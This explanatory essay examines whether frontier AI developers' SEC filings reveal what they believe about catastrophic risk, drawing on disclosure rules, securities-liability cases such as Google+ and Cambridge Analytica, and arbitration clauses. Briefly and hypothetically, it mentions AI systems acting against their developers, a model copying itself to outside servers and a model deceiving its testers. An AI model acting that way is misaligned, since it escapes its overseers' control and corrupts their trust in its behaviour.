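# Securities filings as evidence of what AI companies believe about catastrophic risk

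## What is a risk-factor section, and which AI developers must publish one?

A risk factor is a passage in a securities filing that describes something that could make the investment lose value. Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must publish a section of risk factors when they first offer the shares and every year after that, in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. By December 2026, six frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) had published a risk-factor section: Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI. OpenAI had given the SEC a draft that was not yet public.

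Most of the text in a risk-factor section is about commercial matters such as competitors, lawsuits, suppliers and currency swings. The part relevant to AI safety is what companies tell investors about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass death, damage on a national or global scale, or permanent loss of human control, caused or enabled by AI. Such a catastrophe could come from misuse, in which people deliberately use an AI system to do harm (for example, in a cyberattack or weapons development), or from loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways that people cannot stop or correct. Companies and executives who mislead investors about a serious risk can end up in court, which is the main reason to read a filing differently from a blog post.

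### From first draft to annual report

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public for the first time files a registration statement called Form S-1. It contains the prospectus, the document on which investors are supposed to base their decision. The company, its chief executive, its chief financial officer, its chief accounting officer and a majority of its directors sign the S-1. The company chooses when to go to market, so the filing has no due date, but the company cannot sell shares until the SEC declares the statement effective. Before then, SEC staff read the text and send comments. The company replies and fills in missing information through amendments (S-1/A), which are usually complete revised versions with new signatures. Anyone can read the S-1 and its amendments for free on EDGAR, the SEC's online database, and compare versions to see how the wording changed.

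Large companies now tend to begin registering their shares with a confidential draft. Congress gave smaller "emerging growth" companies this option in 2012, and the SEC opened it to all companies in 2017, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *Securities and Exchange Commission Expands Nonpublic Review Process for Draft Registration Statements* explains. The draft does not appear on EDGAR when the company submits it, and nobody has to sign it, because it is not yet legally a filing. The company must publish the registration statement and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before the road show, the meetings where executives pitch the shares to big investors, according to the accountancy firm BDO's *New Accommodations for Nonpublic Review of Draft Registration Statements*. The SEC releases its staff's comment letters and the company's answers no sooner than 20 business days after the statement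 takes effect.

Anthropic went through the process in under six months. It disclosed a confidential submission on 1 June 2026. On 26 October, Anthropic (2026) filed its S-1 publicly, with the number of shares and the price range still undetermined. The SEC declared the statement effective on 18 November, and the same day Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for an offering of about $81 billion. The comment letters can therefore come out in mid-December at the earliest. They will be worth reading because a new sentence about AI in an amendment may have come from a regulator's question rather than a change of mind inside the company.

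Once its shares trade, a company must file reports on a schedule. The fullest is the annual Form 10-K, which includes risk factors in Item 1A. Federal regulation gives the largest companies 60 days from the end of their financial year to file it, and the next tier 75 days (eCFR, *Form 10-K, for annual and transition reports*). The same people who sign an S-1, including a majority of the board, must sign the 10-K.

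Companies file Form 10-Q, the quarterly report, after each of the first three quarters, within 40 days for larger companies and 45 for the rest. An authorised officer and the chief financial or accounting officer sign it. It only has to give material changes to the risk factors. (A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in making a decision.) Companies use Form 8-K to report sudden news, such as a bankruptcy or the departure of a chief executive. They generally have four business days to file it, and a single authorised officer signs it. It has no risk-factor section, and the events that require a filing do not specifically include an accident with an AI system. Companies file all three forms on EDGAR.

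Anyone comparing a company's wording with events needs these dates, and there may soon be fewer of them. A rule the SEC proposed in May 2026 would let companies replace their three 10-Qs a year with one half-yearly Form 10-S (SEC, 2026). The new form would still have to report material changes to risk factors, according to the law firm Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting*, but compulsory updates between annual reports would fall from three to one. The rule was still a proposal on 24 November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) criticised it for overstating the benefits.

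A filing is limited as evidence by who signs it. Executives and directors sign, but the researchers who test a model for dangerous capabilities do not unless they also hold one of those offices, so their concerns appear in the filing only if management and its lawyers include them.

### What Item 105 asks for

Regulation S-K is the SEC's rulebook for the parts of a filing that are not financial statements, and its Item 105 governs risk factors in both the S-1 and the 10-K. FindLaw's *(Item 105) Risk factors* reproduces the rule, which requires a company to discuss the "material factors" that make buying its securities speculative or risky. The company must organise the discussion under relevant headings and give each risk a subcaption that adequately describes it. The rule discourages risks that could apply to any company, and a company that includes them anyway must put them at the end,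 under the caption "General Risk Factors". If the section is longer than 15 pages, the company must also put a bulleted or numbered summary of no more than two pages near the front of the document. Both the section and the summary must be in plain English.

Item 105 also requires companies to explain "how each risk affects the registrant or the securities being offered" (the registrant is the company). Because the rule concerns harm to the company and its shares, a pandemic that someone engineered with a chatbot's help would appear in a risk factor as lawsuits, new regulation, lost customers or a ruined reputation. The rule covers deaths only through such effects. It also doesn't require companies to say how likely a risk is, how it ranks against the others, or what they are doing about it, so a filing can comply in full without revealing whether management puts the chance of a catastrophe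 at one in ten or one in a million.

In 1964, the SEC first advised sellers of speculative securities to list their main risks in "short, concise paragraphs", and in 1982 it made this a requirement for all offerings, according to a history in Corporate Compliance Insights. The requirement applied only when a company sold shares, so an established company that was not selling any could go years without writing a risk factor. In 2005, the SEC extended the requirement to annual and quarterly reports, which is why long yearly series exist for companies such as Microsoft and Amazon.

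Paul Atkins, who was an SEC commissioner in 2005 and now chairs the agency, has said that regulators at the time expected the section to run "two or three pages". *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier industry report's finding that recent filings by Fortune 500 companies averaged 13 pages of risk-related content. The SEC tried to shorten the section with its *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020), in force since 9 November 2020. The rule replaced the old standard of the "most significant" factors with "material" ones, and added the separate caption for general risks and the compulsory summary. The agency predicted more tailored and possibly shorter sections, as quoted in the National Law Review.

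Atkins evidently thinks this did not work. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) reports that in a speech on 17 February 2026 he complained that risk factors had become one of the longest parts of the 10-K, and that worry about legal liability drove their growth more than any wish to communicate with investors. Atkins wants shorter sections, so he has a reason to exaggerate the faults of the existing ones. No formal proposal to rewrite Item 105 appears to have followed by early December, so every filing since late 2020 falls under the same text. A change in the rule therefore cannot explain a change in a developer's AI wording over that period, though pressure from SEC staff could.

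### Who files, as of December 2026

| Company | Public since | Where its risk factors appear | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1986 | 10-K, with updates in 10-Qs | Year ends 30 June; 10-K due by late August |
| Amazon | 1997 | 10-K, with updates in 10-Qs | Year ends 31 December; 10-K due by about 1 March |
| Alphabet | 2004, as Google | 10-K, with updates in 10-Qs | As for Amazon |
| Meta | 2012, as Facebook | 10-K, with updates in 10-Qs | As for Amazon |
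| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | June 2026 | Form S-1 and its amendments, then 10-Qs | First 10-K due in early 2027 |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | Form S-1 and its amendments | First 10-K due in early 2027 |
| OpenAI | Not listed | Nowhere public | Confidential draft announced 8 June 2026 |

The companies' records differ greatly in length. Four of them have published risk factors every year since before they had a significant AI business, so their filings show when AI risks first appeared. SpaceX had only recently combined with xAI when it went public. *OpenAI Joins IPO Race With Confidential Filing*, written that June, describes SpaceX as days away from what Wall Street expected to be the largest share offering ever. Anthropic's public text dates from 26 October. For these two companies, changes in wording can be tracked only across a few months of drafts and amendments, which companies also revise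 for reasons specific to a share sale.

OpenAI announced its draft because it expected it to leak, and said that it had not decided on timing and that "it may be a while", according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *'We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it'* (2026). No public version had appeared by early December. OpenAI could reach the $852 billion valuation reported in the same story without publishing a risk-factor section because the requirement applies to public offerings, and the company has raised its money privately.

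Several other developers of advanced models publish no risk factors with the SEC, so filings provide no evidence of what they believe about catastrophic risk. These developers include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, Mistral AI in France, and Safe Superintelligence, a private American company.

### The thesis in three claims

Developers also describe the dangers of their models in documents that securities law does not require. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. A risk report is the developer's periodic published assessment of the catastrophic risk from its models. A system card is a document on testing and safety that the developer publishes with a model. A press statement is anything the company or its leaders tell the public in a news release, blog or interview.

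The case for preferring filings to these rests on three claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

1. Filings contain information about catastrophic risk. A reader learns something about this company's view of the danger that boilerplate, the standard wording that would fit almost any company, would not have supplied.
2. Changes in filings follow changes in internal belief. When the people who run the company or build its models become more worried, or less, the wording moves with them.
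3. Filings do both of these things better than safety frameworks, risk reports, system cards and press statements do.

A filing could be informative without reflecting changes in what the company believes, for instance if lawyers wrote one frank passage and then reused it for five years. Even a filing that accurately reflected those changes could be a worse guide than a system card from the same month.

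There is some reason for caution in inferring a company's beliefs from the wording of its filings. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies for AI keywords and found that the share mentioning AI among their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024, with most of the rise after 2022. The increase included banks and property companies. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI as a risk without mentioning it in the description of their own business. Companies that mentioned AI anywhere in the filing typically gave it a handful of sentences. A developer that added a paragraph on AI in 2023 did so alongside thousands of companies with no models of their own, so the date alone is very little evidence of what its researchers had come to think. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also cite earlier research on climate and cybersecurity,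 where companies often played down a risk until regulators pressed them to report it.

Informed people disagree about how legal pressure affects disclosures. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that the threat of enforcement, lawsuits and even criminal charges makes disclosures generally good. Atkins, in the speech that Foley & Lardner describe, blames the fear of liability for bloated disclosures. Both could be right, since a company that fears liability has a strong reason to mention a danger but hardly any reason to reveal how large it thinks the danger is.

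## What can a company be held liable for saying or leaving out?

US securities law makes a company liable for false statements of material fact and for true statements that mislead investors because the company left something out. It does not make a company liable for every important fact it does not disclose. Shareholders mostly sue under two provisions. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers registration statements such as the S-1. Rule 10b-5, which the SEC issued under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, covers misleading statements in connection with the purchase or sale of a security, whether in a 10-K, a blog post or an interview.

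### Section 11 and Rule 10b-5

Section 11 is the harsher provision for a company that has just gone public. The U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement* allows anyone who acquired the shares to sue if any part of the registration statement was materially false when it took effect, or omitted a material fact that the rules required or that was needed to keep the rest from being misleading. Buyers can sue the company, everyone else who signed the statement, every director and the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares to investors), without having to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Supreme Court called the company's liability "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements".

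Directors and underwriters, unlike the company, have a due-diligence defence. They escape liability if they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe that the statement was true. Outside directors and bankers therefore risk their own money if they approve a passage about AI risk without asking the people who test the models.

Under Section 11, buyers can recover the difference between what they paid, up to the offering price, and what the shares are worth after the fall, minus any part of the loss that the defendants can show had another cause. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares, so if the price halved because of something the prospectus had concealed, claims could reach about $40 billion. Section 11 applies to the text of the registration statement on the day it took effect, 18 November for Anthropic. Until then, the company could correct its October filing without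 being liable under Section 11 for the earlier wording.

Section 11 also covers only shares that the buyer can trace to the allegedly misleading registration statement, as the Supreme Court held unanimously in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). The plaintiff had bought shares in the messaging company Slack after it listed directly on an exchange, with 118 million registered and 165 million unregistered shares available for sale from the first day. In an ordinary offering, employees and early investors usually agree not to sell for some months, so at first every share on the market is traceable. Once their shares mix with the others, most new buyers can no longer trace their own and lose the claim.

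Rule 10b-5 covers far more statements, but cases under it are harder to win. Judge Sandra Ikuta (2021), in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation*, listed what shareholders must prove: a material misstatement or omission, scienter, a connection with a purchase or sale, reliance on the statement, and a loss caused by the misstatement. Scienter means an intent to deceive or "deliberate recklessness", which is an extreme departure from ordinary care. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 requires the complaint to state specific facts that support a strong inference of scienter, at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. Shareholders usually have to meet this requirement before they can demand the company's internal documents.

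| | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | The registration statement, as of the day it takes effect | Any statement in connection with buying or selling a security |
| Who can sue | Buyers who can trace their shares to it | Buyers and sellers who lost money, and the SEC |
| State of mind | Irrelevant for the company; due-diligence defence for directors and underwriters | Intent to deceive or deliberate recklessness |
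| Omissions | Liability if the rules required the fact, or if leaving it out misleads | Liability only if leaving it out makes another statement misleading |
| Cause of the loss | Defendants must prove that something else caused it | Shareholders must prove that the misstatement caused it |

To decide what a corporation knew, courts look at what its senior officers knew. A safety researcher's fears would generally count against the company under Rule 10b-5 only if those officers knew of them. This gives a badly run company a reason to keep alarming memos from its chief executive.

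The rule also applies to shares that a company sells privately. OpenAI has published no risk factors, but investors could still sue if it misled them in a funding round. Deliberate violations of the Exchange Act can be crimes, with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Voluntary safety documents therefore carry legal risk too, and some states have added laws on what developers say about catastrophic risk. The S-1 differs from voluntary documents mainly because an honest mistake in it can cost the company billions.

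### How likely and how bad

Both provisions cover only material facts. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about what shareholders needed to know before voting on a merger, the Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. The Court rejected a looser test, under which a fact was material if an investor "might" find it important, because it worried that managers afraid of liability would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

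In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on its probability and magnitude, weighed together, so a small chance of a very large event can be material. Basic, a supplier to the steel industry, had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks while the talks were going on. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued over the higher price they had missed.

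Suppose an accident with a model would make a developer's shares worthless. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, a 1% chance of that accident means an expected loss of 83 cents a share, which many investors would want to know about. A one-in-a-million chance means an expected loss of less than a hundredth of a cent. Courts have set no numerical threshold for materiality, but a company whose leaders privately put the chance at several per cent would struggle to argue that the risk was immaterial.

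The calculation has a limit, because shareholders cannot lose more than the value of their shares. An engineered pandemic that bankrupts the company and an accounting fraud that bankrupts it would both cost them $83 a share. The probability is also hard to establish. A court can judge how likely a merger was from board minutes, bankers' instructions and draft contracts. But experts on AI disagree about the chance of catastrophe by orders of magnitude, so it would be very difficult for a shareholder to prove a company's figure wrong, or for the company to prove it right.

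### Beliefs and silence

Much of what a developer says about catastrophic risk is opinion. The leading case on liability for opinions is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), about a pharmacy company that said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Supreme Court that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about how it reached that opinion, for example that it never consulted a lawyer or that its lawyers had advised the opposite. She added that the company need not mention a single junior lawyer's doubts if six senior colleagues had overruled them.

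A developer that writes "we believe our safeguards are adequate" would therefore risk liability if it had not tested them, or if its safety team had concluded that they were inadequate. It could leave out one researcher's concerns if many others were satisfied. The law lets a company report its official view without reporting how much its staff disagree, which limits what filings can show about insiders' beliefs.

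In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that "pure omissions" do not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that deals with misleading statements, even if SEC rules required the company to disclose the fact. Half-truths can violate it. The Court illustrated the difference with a child who eats a whole cake. He commits a pure omission if he doesn't tell his parents, and tells a half-truth if he says that he had dessert. Macquarie had not discussed with investors a coming international shipping rule that would make a high-sulphur fuel oil its subsidiary stored much less useful. Its shares fell 41% when it announced that customers were renting less storage.

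If a 10-K never mentioned loss of control, shareholders would probably have no claim under Rule 10b-5 for the silence alone, though the SEC could still enforce Item 105. Including one reassuring sentence on the subject would expose the company to more lawsuits than saying nothing. In an S-1, however, silence about a material risk can create liability, because Section 11 covers omissions of facts that the rules required the company to disclose. A company preparing to sell shares therefore has a reason to bring up dangers it never mentioned to investors before, even if nobody there has become more worried.

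### The safe harbour and the IPO exception

Companies would say little about the future if shareholders could sue over every forecast that failed. The 1995 Act therefore created a safe harbour, which protects forward-looking statements from private lawsuits if they are accompanied by meaningful warnings. Judge Margaret McKeown (2023), in *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation*, gave the example of Twitter, which told investors that it would improve an advertising product gradually "over multiple quarters" and was "not there yet". The safe harbour protected Twitter even though it did not mention a software bug that was affecting the product. The Act also protects a forecast if the shareholders cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false.

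The warnings that provide this protection are largely the risk factors. A paragraph about dangerous AI can therefore help protect a company from liability for an optimistic statement about growth elsewhere, so a lawyer would want it included whether or not management worries about the danger.

The statute's safe harbour excludes initial public offerings. Congress limited it to companies that already report to the SEC, whose earlier forecasts investors can compare with results. Microsoft's 10-K can qualify, but the prospectuses for SpaceX's and Anthropic's initial public offerings could not. Courts partly fill this gap by applying an older doctrine called "bespeaks caution" to offerings, under which specific warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading. Neither the safe harbour nor the doctrine protects a false statement about the present or the past. Courts have had to decide whether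 a warning about the future can amount to such a statement.

### The Google+ bug

Ikuta's account of the events at Google comes from the allegations in a complaint by Rhode Island, which had invested its employees' pension money in Alphabet. In early 2018, Google's investigators found a bug in Google+, the company's social network. Since 2015, the bug had let outside developers collect data that users had marked as private, including email addresses, birth dates and relationship status. Google kept only two weeks of relevant logs, so it could not tell who had misused the data. It estimated that the bug had exposed hundreds of thousands of people. The investigation also found other security weaknesses.

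Facebook was then facing a scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data. Around April, Google's legal and policy staff warned in a memo that disclosure would attract immediate interest from regulators, and said it "almost guarantees" that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, would have to testify before Congress. According to the complaint, Pichai read the memo and approved a plan to keep quiet.

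Alphabet's 10-K for 2017 had warned that privacy problems "could" damage its reputation and results. On 23 April 2018 Alphabet filed a 10-Q in which it repeated the warning by reference and reported "no material changes" to its risk factors. It did the same in July. On 8 October the Wall Street Journal revealed the bug and the decision to conceal it, and Alphabet's shares fell by about $76 over three days.

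A lower court dismissed Rhode Island's lawsuit, but in June 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived the part about the two 10-Qs. Ikuta held that a warning about what "could" or "may" happen can mislead a reasonable investor if the company knows it has already happened. Alphabet argued that it had fixed the bug before filing, that no user had suffered harm, and that its revenue had risen. The court rejected these arguments because Google's business depended on trust, and a bug that had lasted three years suggested wider problems with its security.

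The court also dismissed the claims about ten other statements. Pichai had told investors that Google had a "very robust and strong privacy program", and another executive had written to a senator about its "longstanding commitment" to users. Ikuta called such statements vague commitments, aspirations or "puffery", which investors know to discount. This is some of the best evidence for treating filings differently from press statements, because the same company hid the same problem in both, and at this stage only the filings left it open to liability. An AI developer's statement that it is "committed to safety" would probably count as puffery too.

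The Supreme Court declined to hear Alphabet's appeal in March 2022 (Jim Hamilton Blog, *SCOTUS Won't Hear Alphabet's Appeal*, 2022). Alphabet agreed to a $350 million settlement in 2024.

### Cambridge Analytica

Facebook, now Meta, had a similar problem, but its history was more public. In 2014 the academic Aleksandr Kogan put a personality quiz on the site. According to McKeown's account of the complaint, about 250,000 people took it, but Kogan collected data on more than 30 million, most of whom had not agreed to this. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica, which used it to sort American voters by personality. Facebook employees raised concerns in September 2015, and The Guardian reported on the database that December. Facebook asked for the data to be deleted. In June 2016 it learned that Cambridge Analytica had received more data than the firm had admitted, and the firm's chief executive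 refused to certify that all the data had been deleted.

In February 2017, Facebook warned in its 10-K that a failure to prevent improper access to user data "could result in the loss or misuse of such data". It did not say that this had already happened. When the full extent of the misuse became public in March 2018, Facebook's shares fell nearly 18% in a week, a loss of more than $100 billion in market value.

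The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2023 that shareholders could sue over the warning. McKeown objected that Facebook had presented the risk as "purely hypothetical" when "that exact risk had already transpired". It did not matter that Facebook could not yet know how much its reputation would suffer.

Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented. He pointed out that the 10-K warned of harm to Facebook's business and reputation, and that nobody had shown that such harm had occurred by February 2017. In his view, a sensible investor would not read "a breach could harm our business" as a promise that there had been no breaches. McKeown took the "risk" in a risk factor to be the misuse of data, while Bumatay took it to be the damage to the company. Item 105 supports Bumatay to some extent, since it requires companies to explain how a risk affects the company or its securities. But McKeown's reading is closer to how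 an ordinary person would understand the sentence, and an investor would want to know that misuse that could lead to the damage had already occurred.

Facebook acknowledged in the same section of its 10-K that malware, phishing and hacking had "occurred on our systems in the past", but this general admission did not protect it because Kogan had not hacked anything. By the same logic, a developer that admitted that users sometimes get around its safeguards would not have told investors that a model had disobeyed its own developers.

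The case over Facebook's press statements complicates the contrast in the Google+ case. In March 2017 a spokesperson told reporters that the company's investigation had found nothing to suggest wrongdoing. The court dismissed the claim over that statement because the shareholders had not shown that the spokesperson knew otherwise. But it let them sue over several assurances by Mark Zuckerberg and others that users controlled their data, including one from a press conference. So a concrete claim by an informed executive can create liability wherever the executive makes it.

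Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court, which heard the case on 6 November 2024. *The Supreme Court Dismisses Facebook's Writ of Certiorari*, by the plaintiffs' law firm Labaton, reports that Facebook asked whether a company must disclose that a risk has materialised even if the past event poses no known threat to its future business. It also reports that Kagan told Facebook's lawyer at the hearing that the inquiry was "more contextual than your position allows for". Sixteen days later, in the one-sentence opinion *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024), the Court dismissed the appeal as "improvidently granted", meaning the justices decided that they should not have taken it. This left the Ninth Circuit's ruling in force without endorsing it for the rest of the country.

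### From "may" to "has"

The two rulings give lawyers a reason to change "may" to "has" once something has gone wrong. Conventus Law advises companies not to describe a risk as hypothetical if it has already occurred. Mondaq's *Derisking Your Risk Disclosures*, written a week after the Alphabet decision, suggests an easier option, which is to add a disclaimer that the company, by listing a risk, is not representing that it hasn't already materialised. It also advises against claiming "no material changes" when there has been one. Whether or not the disclaimer holds up in court, a company that uses it can leave "may" in place for years without investors knowing whether anything has happened.

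Some other courts are less strict. Ikuta declined to follow the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee. In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), a case about the owner of KFC, that court held that a warning of future harm generally does not mislead investors about a company's present condition. The decision was unpublished, so it does not bind later courts. In its appeal, Alphabet counted the Fourth and Sixth Circuits on its side and the First, Third, Ninth and D.C. Circuits against it, according to Jim Hamilton Blog. Alphabet had an interest in making the disagreement look large, because the Supreme Court is more likely to take a case when lower courts conflict. The split matters less for AI because the Ninth Circuit covers the headquarters of Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic in California and of Microsoft and Amazon in Washington State. SpaceX is an exception,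 with its headquarters in Texas.

A change from "may" to "has" in a developer's risk factors is therefore fairly good evidence that its management knows of an incident. It is much weaker evidence that anyone now thinks a catastrophe is more likely, because the company may have expected such incidents all along. When a company rewords its warnings shortly before selling shares, as Anthropic did in November 2026, it may have done so out of legal caution or because it changed its mind.

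The rule has a further limit for catastrophic risk, because it applies only to events that have already happened. It can force a company to admit that criminals have used its model, or that a model has deceived its testers. But a catastrophe such as human extinction is hypothetical until it happens, so a company can describe it that way without hiding a past event.

Publishing an incident elsewhere can also weaken a lawsuit over the filing, because the filing does not mislead investors who already know the truth. Facebook argued that press coverage from 2015 to 2017 had already informed investors about the misuse of data. In the Northern District of California's *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2026), Judge Edward Davila rejected this defence, partly because most of the articles mentioned the data only in passing and partly because news outlets, not Facebook, had disclosed the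 misuse. A developer that described an incident prominently in its own system card would have a better argument. If its 10-K then said only that such incidents "may" occur, that would not necessarily mean it was hiding something.

### Is the threat strong enough to make companies candid?

So far the penalties have been small for companies of this size. Alphabet's $350 million settlement was less than two days of its 2023 profit. *Hypothetical Risk Factors* (2021) cites the SEC's own action against Facebook in 2019 over the same kind of warning. Facebook paid $100 million, about half a day's revenue, without admitting or denying the charge. Executives may care more about the embarrassment, the years of legal work and the release of their emails than about the money.

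The process is also slow. Davila let the risk-factor claim go ahead on 27 February 2026, nine years after Facebook filed the 10-K. That ruling decided only which claims could proceed, and none of the Facebook or Google+ rulings established that the companies had committed fraud. An executive deciding today how frankly to write about AI might expect to have left the company before a court rules on the filing.

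In that case, Facebook's lawyers told Davila that it made no sense to think the company would try to deceive the public through "risk factors buried in a voluminous SEC filing drafted by lawyers". Davila replied that informing the market is "the very purpose" of these filings, so a company that puts false statements in them misinforms the market. He was right about the law. But Facebook, now Meta, is one of the six frontier developers that publish risk factors, and it has argued in court that its own are an obscure place to tell investors anything. That is a reason for caution about treating them as the company's most considered view.

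Companies also face liability almost entirely for warning too little, because shareholders sue when bad news makes the price fall. Someone who sold because a prospectus was too gloomy could sue in theory, as the sellers in *Basic* did over the false denials. But they would have to prove the warning false, and a statement that something "could" happen is almost impossible to disprove. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market group that supported Facebook, complained in *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024) that the Ninth Circuit's approach would make companies disclose immaterial past incidents and confuse investors. Anthropic's S-1 has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*.

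A company risks little by adding a warning, so the warning is weak evidence of what the company believes. Disclosure choices that increase its legal risk are more informative. These include making a specific claim that a danger is low, removing an old warning, and admitting that something has already gone wrong, which can lead to lawsuits from people who bought shares before they knew.

### Arbitration

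Shareholders can enforce these rules only if they can afford to sue. Most cases are class actions, in which one investor sues on behalf of thousands. Someone who lost $5,000 wouldn't pay for a securities case alone. In *The SEC's Embrace of Mandatory Arbitration in IPOs*, Glancy Law, a firm that represents shareholders, counts 207 new securities class actions in 2025, some of them about AI.

Companies now have a way to block such suits. For decades, the SEC in practice kept companies from going public if they required shareholders to take disputes to arbitration, a usually private procedure in which an arbitrator, rather than a court, decides the case. The commissioners voted 3–1 on 17 September 2025 to drop this objection, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Issues Policy Statement Permitting Arbitration Clauses in Registration Statements* (2025). *SEC Weighs in on Mandatory Arbitration Provisions*,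 by Bell, Ben-Tzur and colleagues, quotes the SEC as saying that an arbitration clause "will not impact decisions regarding whether to accelerate the effectiveness" of a registration statement.

SpaceX was the first major company to use this in an IPO, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer to Implement the SEC's New Shareholder Arbitration Policy* (2026). Intelligize's *SpaceX Goes Where No Issuer Has Gone Before* cites Reuters reporting that the company's bylaws make shareholders give up jury trials and class actions. Shareholders must first take their claims to the Texas Business Court, a state court for commercial disputes. A state court cannot hear claims under the Exchange Act, so cases under Rule 10b-5 would go to arbitration under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce. Section 11 claims would stay in the Texas court.

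Courts may not enforce the whole clause. According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions*, the ban on class actions will probably be strongest for Rule 10b-5 claims, because the Federal Arbitration Act supports it, and easier to challenge for Section 11 claims. SpaceX also wants the Texas court to apply the demanding pleading rules of the 1995 Act. The law professor Ann Lipton, cited in Deminor's *How SpaceX's IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders*, says it is unresolved whether a private agreement can require this. Deminor funds lawsuits, so it has an interest in keeping them possible. Lipton also thinks the provisions together could greatly reduce shareholders' practical ability to sue as a group, according to The D&O Diary's *SpaceX's IPO Filing and the Expanding Use of Litigation Deterrence Provisions* (2026). *Letter to SEC re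 SpaceX IPO* (9 June 2026) urged the SEC to make SpaceX abandon mandatory arbitration before going public, but SpaceX went public that month with the clause in place.

It is unclear whether Anthropic, a Delaware corporation, adopted a similar clause. Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Reverses Prohibition on Mandatory Arbitration Provisions* says that a 2025 change to Delaware corporate law arguably bars such clauses for federal securities claims. *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) argues that the change does not cover arbitration, and that federal law would override it if it did.

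Arbitration would not stop the SEC or prosecutors from bringing cases. But it weakens the argument that fear of shareholder lawsuits keeps companies honest in their filings, and more so for SpaceX than for the other developers. It could also deprive the public of unusually good evidence. Rhode Island's complaint described an internal memo, who had read it and what they decided. In a private arbitration, a similar memo about a dangerous model might never become public.

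### What regulators have done about AI claims

The SEC's best-known AI cases are about companies that exaggerated what their technology could do, a practice known as "AI washing". In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025, the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for drive-through restaurants and had understated how often the system needed human help. That April, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that contract workers were making by hand. These cases are relatively easy to prove because investigators can check whether the product did what the company claimed.

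The SEC's proposed switch to half-yearly reports would reduce what companies must say. On that schedule, Alphabet would not have had to file the April 2018 report in which it first claimed that its risk factors had not materially changed.

No court appears to have decided whether an AI developer misled investors about catastrophic risk, so the lawyers who draft warnings about that risk have to extrapolate from cases about leaked user data. In those cases, the leak had already happened, the company had documents about it, and the share price fell when the news came out.

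## How could one tell whether a filing reflects what insiders believe?

A researcher could check whether a company's filings reflect what its insiders believe by comparing changes in the wording with dated evidence of those beliefs from other sources, such as the memo in the Google+ case. One memo can show that a company hid something, but a researcher would need a long series of filings and a matching series of internal evidence to show that the wording generally changes when insiders become more or less worried.

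Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for AI developers. Finance researchers have studied the risk factors in thousands of companies' filings, but mostly to test whether the wording predicts share prices.

### Comparing filings with internal evidence

The researcher would start by collecting every version of a company's risk factors. For an established company, these are in the 10-Ks and the updates in 10-Qs. For a company that has just gone public, they are in the S-1, its amendments and the earlier drafts. The researcher would then compare each version with the one before and mark everything the company added, cut or reworded, ignoring passages that only moved.

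Two people who have not seen the internal evidence would then code each change separately. If they often disagree, the codes are too vague. Four codes cover most of what matters here:

| Code | Invented example | What it may show | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| New risk | A developer warns for the first time that a model could copy itself to outside servers | Management has begun to take the danger seriously | A competitor published the same warning |
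| Hypothetical turned into fact | "May fail" becomes "have failed" | Management knows of an incident | Lawyers want to avoid a case like Facebook's |
| Named incident | The company describes a particular cyberattack that criminals carried out with its model | Management thinks the event is material | Journalists had already reported it |
| Removed sentence | "We test every model before release" disappears | The practice has stopped, or nobody is willing to sign the claim | The company shortened the whole section |

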